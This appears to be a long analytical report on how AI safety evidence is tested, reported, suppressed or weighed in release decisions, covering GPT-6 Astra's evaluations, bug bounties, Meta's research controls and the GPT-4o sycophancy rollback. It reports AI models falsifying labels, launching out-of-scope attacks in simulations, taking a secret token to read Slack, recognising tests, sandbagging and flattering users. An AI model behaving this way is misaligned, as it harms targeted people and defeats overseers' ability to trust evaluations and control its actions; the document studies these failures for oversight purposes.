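Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how easily a small sample can miss a real fault. In one test, the model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that rate, a sample of 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of including no falsified labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, falsified labels far more often, in 36 of 100 runs. Samples as large as Astra's are practical only when each run is cheap. Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was $429, and 10,000 runs at that price would cost over $4 million.

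The 1% bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Testers often run the same scenario several times, and if the scenario largely determines what the model does, the repeats add little information. In the extreme case, running 60 scenarios five times each amounts to 60 trials, not 300, and the bound rises to about 5%. Missed failures also raise the bound. If graders catch four failures in five, 300 independent runs with no recorded failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.25%.

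Even a perfect calculation covers only situations like the ones in the test. OpenAI added a similar warning to the Astra card six days after publishing it, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### When a model recognises the test

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because Astra recognised testing so often and Apollo had so little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

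If a model recognises half of 300 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 150 provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The same formula then gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 1% on its failure rate in such situations. If it recognises 90% of the tests, 30 informative runs remain and the bound is 9.5%.

Testers can make this correction only when the model writes down its suspicion. Astra often produces shorter chains of thought than Sol and leaves out more of what a monitor would need, so it may have recognised more of Apollo's tests than its chains of thought show. The card suggests treating results like these much like results on a test the model had already seen in training.

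In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in a simulation and tested several models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, while earlier Anthropic models often did. That could be real progress, but Opus 5.5 also reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, which may explain part of the difference. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

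A model that thinks it is being tested can look worse as well as better, because it may do things it would not do to real people. This is the main doubt about AISI's test of Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people install. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each scenario, the model faced a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses of the computers and people involved, so nothing Astra did reached a real system.

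Astra attacked a target outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ran out of budget while the model was still preparing an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do such things for ordinary users.

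Clearer instructions sharply reduced Astra's attacks. In the ten scenarios that had led to the most attacks in early tests, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. A developer could fairly attribute most of the problem to unclear instructions, but a critic could answer that Astra still attacked four times despite a very clear instruction, and that real users often don't spell everything out.

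Souly and colleagues think recognising the simulation may have driven some of Astra's attacks. If it drove all of them, the test is much weaker evidence of how Astra would act in real life. The investigation of Mythos 5 gives a reason to doubt that recognising the simulation explains every attack. In July, this Anthropic model described real people it was attacking as simulated. AISI recreated the moment before the attack and edited the model's notes to add evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When AISI added a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

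A model that can persuade itself that real people are simulated may attack them for the same reason it attacks simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right. When a model recognises a simulation, a clean result can lose most of its value, but a bad result is still some evidence of how the model would behave in reality. However, the evidence that a model will mistake real situations for simulated ones comes mainly from Mythos 5, and Astra may be better at telling them apart.

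### From the tester's report to the system card

A finding needs a severity grade before anyone will act on it, and early grades can be wrong, for example when graders consider each flaw separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought neither flaw would be useful to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

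Definitions affect grades too. OpenAI rates its models' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan. In one level 3 case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found 34 cases at level 3 for Astra, 73 for Sol, and none at level 4 for either. Astra's lower count is encouraging, but the absence of level 4 cases is harder to interpret because a grader has to infer a plan from the final turn of a conversation.

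The last step is the system card. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day the release began, with a section on AISI's results. According to the card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI's own post, dated 28 September, gave a main figure of 29.2%. AISI had made the simulation more realistic in the meantime, which could explain much of the gap. If so, the figure available on release day came from a cruder test, and the better figure was published 25 days later, too late to affect the launch.

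The card's summary of AISI's work also omits Sol's rate, and this omission matters more than the difference between 12% and 29.2%. The card's safety overview says Astra is better than Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but in AISI's test Astra went out of scope more than four times as often as Sol. Someone who read only the card would not know that an outside test had ranked the two models the other way round. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI mostly tested ordinary work and AISI tested hacking exercises that had gone badly. The security company Socket makes a similar point in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested but not that it will respect scope everywhere.

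This may have an innocent explanation, since AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out and may not have had a comparison with Sol to offer. The card does report the attacks, the fake identities and the model's habit of treating an automated reply as permission. It also includes Apollo's view that its own reassuring results prove little, which a company keen to hide bad news would have left out. However, these details come deep in a very long document, and a director short of time would probably read only the overview, whose seven points mention neither AISI nor Apollo.

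OpenAI states in the card that it was confident in releasing Astra because its own alignment evaluations showed the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. OpenAI also released Astra with the classifiers that AISI had switched off and with new monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. AISI had argued that such defences were becoming more important, so the launch was consistent with that part of its findings. Nothing here suggests that AISI's result changed the decision, and it may simply have supported safeguards that OpenAI already planned.

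### Reports that nobody asked for

Some findings come from people who have no agreement with the developer. Many companies invite such reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The terms of a bounty also act as a screen, because they tell researchers what the company will look at. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it paid for security holes in its software but excluded problems with what its models say, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). OpenAI said these problems were not separate bugs that engineers could fix one by one, and it sent people who found them to a feedback form.

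The explanation is reasonable, since nobody can patch a model's tendency the way they patch a server. But under the rule, a finding's chance of getting a proper review doesn't depend on its importance. An attack like CAISI's, which combined two software flaws with a weakness in the model's behaviour, would fall into both categories. OpenAI later ran separate bounties for biology-related jailbreaks, with a top prize of $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on a whole set of questions. Applicants had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, which limited how many people could take part and what they could say afterwards.

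A developer may disregard a report even when it is within scope. Two groups of researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their findings, according to an article of 29 September 2026 that DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. One of Hacktron's researchers said the flaw could have given him full access to employees' Slack messages. OpenAI objected to Hacktron's methods, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

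In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report stalled in the official bounty programme and reached the right engineers only after he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at OpenAI, all of whom responded. The company then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw.

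An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security reports seriously and had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. OpenAI may well have acted quickly once the right people knew, while the researchers are complaining about how long it took for those people to find out. Two cases can't show how often the programme fails, especially as researchers whose reports went smoothly have little reason to call a journalist. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in the article.

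Wardle's story does show that the screen that failed was the official channel, though. The same report stalled there and moved as soon as it went through people he knew, so the quality of the evidence can't have caused the delay. A student with the same finding and no friends at OpenAI would presumably still have been waiting. OpenAI could check for this disparity by comparing how long reports of similar severity from well-known researchers and from strangers take to reach an engineer.

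### Whether the proposed remedies work

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, makes the most ambitious proposal. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, including bad model behaviour, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Reports would have a standard form, so that staff could reproduce the flaws and sort the reports more easily. A shared system would pass reports to other companies, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on competitors' models.

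This would have given Hacktron agreed rules to cite when OpenAI objected to its methods. It would also close the gap that a mixed finding like CAISI's can fall into. The main support for it comes from software companies, many of which once threatened researchers and now pay them. That is a fair precedent for legal protection, but a weaker one for triage. Broader scope means more reports, most of them minor, and without more people to read them, the queue could get longer. Objective-See's report stalled even in a programme with a much narrower scope.

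STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological dangers. The list includes how staff built the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same tasks and how the result bears on the conclusion about risk. Outsiders can score a system card against the list. The Astra card's paragraph on Apollo would do fairly well on a similar standard for deception tests, since it gives the length of access, the kind of checkpoint, the number of runs and Apollo's caveat.

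With a standard like this, readers know which items to expect and can hold a missing one against the developer. But the standard may not improve decisions, because a developer could fill in every item and still leave the most worrying comparison on page 90. Someone could test whether it helps by comparing cards from before and after a company adopts it, and counting how many of the outside testers' main findings appear in the summary that executives read.

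Testers could also insist on a contractual right to publish. Without one, a developer can control what is published about a test as well as the test itself. METR wrote in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information, and that its other reports had not required such approval. Developers can have good reasons to review a report, such as keeping attack methods out of print. A contract could limit the review to confidential material and factual errors, and set a deadline after which the tester may publish anyway.

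The evidence for publication is better than for the other two remedies, though it comes from only a few cases. AISI's report added the comparison with Sol and a revised attack rate to the information in the card. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Irregular's own figures for the model's hacking ability, including success rates on its easiest real-world challenges of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra. Both reports let outsiders check the developer's account against one the developer had not written. However, AISI is a government institute, and a small company that depends on access to the next model may hesitate to use its right to publish if doing so would annoy its client.

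A right to publish after the launch also comes too late to affect the launch decision. For the Astra decision, it would have been more useful for AISI and Apollo to send their full findings directly to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee by a set date. This would take very little extra work from the developer, since the testers have to write the report anyway. Evaluators who work inside the company could do the same with evidence that outsiders never see.

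## How research results are reviewed before they circulate

A company's own researchers can study a model for months, using data that no outside tester will see, but their employer decides what they may study and who may read the results. A study usually depends on four decisions. A manager approves the question and funds the work. Whoever controls the data, such as users' conversations or records of training runs, grants access. Lawyers and communications staff read the plan or the draft and may ask for changes. Someone senior must also approve any publication outside the company.

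A manager who turns down a study before it starts does the most lasting damage, because there is never a result to recover. When a reviewer blocks a finished paper, the researchers still know the result, and a board member or a court can ask for it later.

Later refusals can block either publication or circulation inside the company. Blocking publication keeps a result from outsiders, but the executives who decide on a release can still read it. They may even be more likely to, because a paper that needs several approvals is sent to several people. A block on internal circulation, however, keeps the result from those executives. Publication still helps them indirectly, because outsiders find mistakes. If a team wrongly concludes that a new safeguard stops 95% of attacks, an outsider who tries to repeat the result may discover the error, while colleagues who share the team's assumptions may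 miss it.

### Blocks on publication

Google has reviewed research in this way for years. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google's researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing "sensitive topics", and that reviewers had asked some authors not to portray the company's technology negatively.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind told the newspaper that its teams could still publish under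 the updated policies.

Delaying a paper on a new training method for six months is ordinary trade secrecy and probably does little harm to safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more serious allegation from researchers, who say DeepMind held back work showing its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look good would have published the work on OpenAI's models. The reviewers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, but they would still have been choosing what to publish based on the results, since a paper that found no weakness in anyone's model would have caused no quarrel.

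DeepMind's leaders may still have known about the results. Outside scientists and customers comparing models lost information, as did OpenAI unless DeepMind told it privately.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Four unnamed sources told WIRED that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR, according to Gizmodo.

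OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a team can take on more subjects and still find it harder to publish bad news. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. He has a point, because a company whose product may put people out of work should do more than describe the problem. But governments also need the figures to plan for job losses.

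Similar complaints at OpenAI predate the WIRED report. Fortune (2024) describes Miles Brundage, who led a policy research team there, as one of several people who had trouble over what they wanted to publish. Another was Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member. Sam Altman had criticised her for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company.

Blocking publication can also reduce what executives know, even if nobody hides results from them. Researchers who expect a refusal may choose questions whose results are more likely to be approved, and those who resign take unwritten knowledge with them.

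### Meta's research on child safety

The best-documented allegations that a company blocked research internally concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The research was on social media and virtual reality, not advanced AI models, but the screening is much the same.

Two former Meta researchers testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. One of them, Sattizahn (2025), wrote in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that Meta tightened its controls on research in 2021, after a colleague, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal research on teenagers' mental health. From then on, he said, researchers studying sensitive subjects needed a "legal partner" to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. He alleged that the company chose which questions they could ask, softened their findings, had evidence destroyed, and kept risky work away from colleagues.

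In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44% of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets reported harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. According to Sattizahn, Meta told him to present such harm as an industry-wide problem, then removed questions about psychological harm from later research because the answers were too "risky" to know. An executive who read the reworded report could still learn the 44% figure and ask how Meta's own headsets compared, but removing the questions meant the company collected no new answers about psychological harm.

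*Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) describes a refusal at the same early stage. Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, told senators she could not say what percentage of children experienced harm because Meta had not allowed her to find out. Her legal counterpart told her what she could study and checked that her reports would create no "risk" if they became public. She wrote that the scrutiny grew so strict that she doubted she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later.

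The Washington Post reported that a teenage boy in Germany told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him through a headset. According to PBS (2025), Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the specific allegations. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites documents describing a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra advance review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

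Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It told Fox News that it had never banned research with young people outright and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety. Those approvals are inconsistent with a total ban, but neither witness's statement depends on one. The rejection rate also can't be calculated without knowing how many studies researchers proposed. Approving 180 would mean turning down about 5% of 190 proposals, but 55% of 400. An approved study might also have had its most important question removed.

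The two witnesses' testimony is strong evidence of what Meta told them to do, but weaker evidence of its reasons. Some restrictions may have been justified. For example, Sattizahn complains that staff who examined the use of Meta's smart glasses in a terrorist attack in New Orleans could not share what they learned with the product teams. A criminal investigation can require such secrecy, though a general warning might still have helped the designers.

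### What judges decided about the lawyers' advice

Courts have examined four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers between November 2022 and July 2023. Meta gave the documents to the District of Columbia's attorney general in a lawsuit, then demanded them back, citing attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers out of court. Clients lose this protection if they use the advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District, comparable misconduct.

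Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled against Meta in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of 23 October 2025. She noted that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research when the company was already facing related lawsuits. One document concerned a presentation that researchers planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability, but said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether it had done so.

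Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that no research findings had been deleted or destroyed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. The District's appeals court turned Meta down in July. To win there, Meta needed a record that "clearly and indisputably" ruled out misuse of legal advice, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The appeals court's refusal therefore only mildly supports Williams's finding.

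Two California courts sided with Meta over the same documents in January 2026. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, sets out the federal court's reasoning. A lawyer's advice to destroy evidence can lose its protection. But Meta had kept the versions from before and after the advice, and the court ordered it to produce them so that the plaintiffs could see every change. The court also noted that the California federal courts apply a different legal standard from the District's. In the first two documents, the researchers had discussed rewording a study proposal, but Meta had not made the change. In the fourth, the lawyers had suggested edits to slides, and the slides did change.

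The old slides survived in an archive, so they were still available to the plaintiffs as evidence. But if the researchers presented the edited version, the executives did not see the original and learned less than the researchers had wanted to tell them. A court can rightly find that nobody destroyed anything even when this has happened.

In August 2026, in a case brought by 29 state attorneys general, a federal jury in California saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting teen safety information before it reached Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, and other executives. The states said the lawyers had removed statistics showing that Instagram's algorithms sent content about suicide, eating disorders and violence to teenagers much more often than to adults. Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency, according to MLex (2026). The chat is the most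 direct evidence in any of these cases of information being blocked between researchers and decision-makers, although the employees may not have known what Mosseri learned in other ways.

Business groups worry that rulings like Williams's will make companies afraid to ask for advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) defends lawyers who stop a single employee's speculation from looking like the company's conclusion. It cites a guide for corporate lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". This is a fair reason to remove "this is negligence" from an engineer's notes, since engineers don't decide legal questions, but not to remove a measured rate of harm, which executives need whatever its legal significance.

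Privilege can also restrict circulation by itself. Sharing a privileged document too widely can forfeit the protection, so lawyers have a reason to limit who reads it. Meta seems to have claimed privilege very freely. *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company agreed to let an independent official re-examine potentially thousands of documents it had withheld.

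### Research finding or incident

A result can also fail to reach decision-makers because of how staff categorize it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question. In a post on X, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company called for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

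Researchers are right to wait for a large sample before they claim that an agent has a property, meaning a tendency such as leaving notes for other agents in 3% of runs. An incident is a single event, and a security team needs only one case of an agent breaking into a server to act. A careful scientist may therefore delay sharing an observation to gather more data while the same behaviour is doing damage elsewhere.

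The table compares what typically happens to the same observation under each label, though companies' arrangements differ.

| | Research finding | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The team that noticed it | Responders with power to stop the work |
| First question | How often does this happen, and why? | Is it still happening, and to whom? |
| Deadline | The next paper or system card, if any | Minutes or hours inside the company, sometimes days for authorities |
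| Readers | Other researchers | Security staff, lawyers, executives, perhaps the victim |
| How it ends | Interest moves elsewhere | Someone has to close the case |

In 2026, OpenAI followed this division when it treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and its agents' takeover of part of a German wiki as misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI told Gizmodo that claims its lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the wiki case were false. The division makes some sense, since only the attack had security consequences for an outside company. But staff have to choose the label before anyone knows the consequences, and the team that saw the agents' message board in May could not identify a victim.

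Treating every observation as an incident would create other problems. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach so that legal privilege covers the findings, and fewer people may then be able to read them than if a researcher had posted them on an internal forum. Researchers might also stop mentioning small oddities if each one led to a week of interviews. A sensible compromise is to file an observation as both an incident and a research result whenever a model has done something it had no permission to do. The security team can then close the incident without ending the research.

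### Telling caution from selection by result

Companies have good reasons to review research. A paper on a working jailbreak can teach people to use it. A study of conversations about suicide may identify the people who wrote them. Details of training methods are worth a great deal to competitors. Some studies are bad, and a wrong number presented confidently in an executive's briefing may do more harm than no number. A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company's research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders if Meta released it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He had seen this happen after a famous leak.

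Each of these reasons justifies only a limited restriction. The danger of a jailbreak can justify withholding the prompt, but seldom its success rate. Privacy justifies removing names and rare details. Trade secrets justify delaying publication or leaving out the method. The risk that readers will misunderstand a result is a reason to explain it better, and it hardly applies to a company's own executives, who can ask the author. When a company withholds more than its stated reason requires, outsiders should suspect that it objected to the result itself.

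A suspicion that results were reported selectively is hard to confirm without a list of all the studies conducted. Medicine has such lists, and they have revealed selective reporting on a large scale. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's records of 74 registered trials. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of them were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published in line with the regulator's judgment. As a result, 94% of the trials that doctors could read about in journals appeared positive, while the regulator had the results of all 74.

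AI developers could register studies in the same way. Before collecting data, a team would record its question, its method and who should receive the answer. The entry would remain even if a reviewer later stopped the work, and readers could spot a dropped survey question by comparing the plan with the report. Registration suits planned measurements better than exploration, where researchers often don't know what they are looking for. A company could reasonably limit it to studies that might affect a release or a training run.

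Registration would not catch proposals that managers reject before anyone writes a plan. To catch those, the company would need to log each refusal, including what the researcher proposed, who said no and why. The log would also show whether reviewers treat good and bad news alike. Suppose they refuse 2 of 20 finished studies whose results flatter the company and 9 of 20 whose results look bad for it. If the results did not affect the reviewers' decisions, a gap at least this large against bad news would arise only about 1.5% of the time.

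Such a gap would not prove bad faith, because unflattering results in safety research are often hazardous too, as when a paper shows that a model helps people make weapons. Someone independent would have to check whether the stated reasons fit in a sample of the refusals. When the stated reason is a weak method, the company could ask a second reviewer to judge the study with the results removed, so that the findings can't influence the decision.

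A log of refusals would be embarrassing in some cases, and lawyers may object that it would help anyone who sues. But keeping a record can also protect a company. Meta kept its privilege in the federal court largely because the earlier drafts still existed. Such drafts would also be useful to a board committee. If its members could compare the original slides with the edited ones, they could see what the lawyers had taken out and ask the researchers about it.

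## How mixed results become a safety finding and a release decision

The results that reach a safety report rarely all agree. A model may do well on one test of hacking ability and badly on another, while an expert who has spent a week with it has doubts that neither score reflects. Someone then has to combine all this evidence into a single finding, such as "the model has not reached the High threshold", and the safeguards a developer must have before release depend on that finding.

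The same words can mean that tests give good reason to think a model is harmless, or only that no test has proved it dangerous, which is a much weaker claim.

### Ruling a danger out and showing it present

Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and passing a hard test shows that it has one. A model that can't answer basic questions about computer security is very unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended network, while a model that breaks into one by itself has the ability. Passing an easy test or failing a hard one is weaker evidence. A model that answers all the basic questions may be no more dangerous than a textbook, and a model that fails to break in may only have needed more time or better tools.

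The table puts invented numbers on this. It assumes that 20% of models like the one under test are dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Hard exercise | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |

Suppose a model passes the quiz and fails the exercise. If the two tests err independently, the chance that it is dangerous is 23%, so the reviewers know little more than they did before the tests. They could truthfully report that the tests did not show that the model has reached the threshold, or that the tests could not rule this out.

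In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI accepts that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it. Once every new model passes such a test, developers can no longer use it to show that a model is below the threshold, and the harder tests that remain are poor at showing this.

Astra is an example of how a finding can move from one kind of evidence to the other. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-led tests, Astra ran commands on a computer after a hardened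 browser opened a single file, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had direct demonstrations and could say that Astra did meet it. That conclusion still relied on a reasonable inference, because the definition requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI's examples are browsers and an operating system.

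### What holistic judgment adds and hides

OpenAI calls the step from test results to a finding "holistic judgment", and such judgment would be hard to avoid. If harmless models each take ten tests, and each test has a 5% chance of crossing its preset level, 40% of those models will cross at least one. A rule that counted any crossing would flag all of these, while a rule that required every test to cross would clear a dangerous model that was unusually weak on one test.

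Judgment also lets reviewers account for the quality of a test, as OpenAI did when it doubted the ExploitBench score. They can do the same for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework proposes that staff respond to sandbagging by either finding a way to draw out the model's real ability or assuming a cautious upper estimate of it.

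A safety finding does not show how the reviewers weighed the evidence. A reviewer who puts the chance of danger at 1% and one who puts it at 23% can both sign a statement that the model has not reached the threshold. Discretion can also bias the finding towards release. Reviewers who want a release will look hard for faults in a test with an alarming score and may not look for any in a test with a reassuring one. OpenAI could check for this bias by counting how often its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) departs from the preset levels and how many of those departures make a release easier.

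### Who has to prove what

A company that releases models unless its staff are at least 90% sure they are dangerous would release the model with a 23% chance of being dangerous. On the same evidence, a company that holds models back unless the chance of danger is below 5% would not release it. These two defaults lead to opposite decisions for every estimate between 5% and 90%, so over most of the range the decision depends on the default.

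The 5% figure follows from the formula for pausing after an alert, c / (c + h), if releasing a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one. A company that holds a model back only when it is nearly certain the model is dangerous is implicitly treating delaying a harmless model as the worse mistake.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, low scores on the automated tests are enough for SAG to recommend no further action, but once a model has reached High, SAG can recommend release only if it is "confident" that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. So the developer doesn't have to show that the safeguards work until someone has shown that the model is dangerous. If a model is wrongly judged not to have reached High, the mistake understates the danger and also removes that requirement.

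*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough before they develop or deploy it. The word "enough" matters because nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, and requiring such proof would also keep useful models from the people who defend computer networks. How much proof is reasonable depends partly on whether the developer can undo the release. It can withdraw a chatbot update within a day or two, but it can't recall a model whose files anyone can download.

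### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update of this kind to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

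The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each of a model's answers. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

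OpenAI checked the combined update in four ways before launch.

| Check | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored questions | Generally good, including on behaviour | No launch test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reported obstacle to launch | Aimed mostly at malicious users |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | Too little detail to detect sycophancy |
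| Experts talking to the model | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off | Nobody flagged sycophancy by name |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as it later put it. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the worst effects, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

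### Why the numbers won

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. That seems right, but OpenAI's staff had reasons for doing it. Nearly all their measurements were positive. The experts felt that the new version was slightly odd, but none had identified the fault, and some were more worried about tone and style. It is also awkward to tell colleagues that months of work must wait because of a few people's impressions.

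The A/B test was poor evidence about whether the update flattered users, because OpenAI had both trained and judged the update partly on users' approval. If a model learns to flatter people in training, they will probably like it in a trial too.

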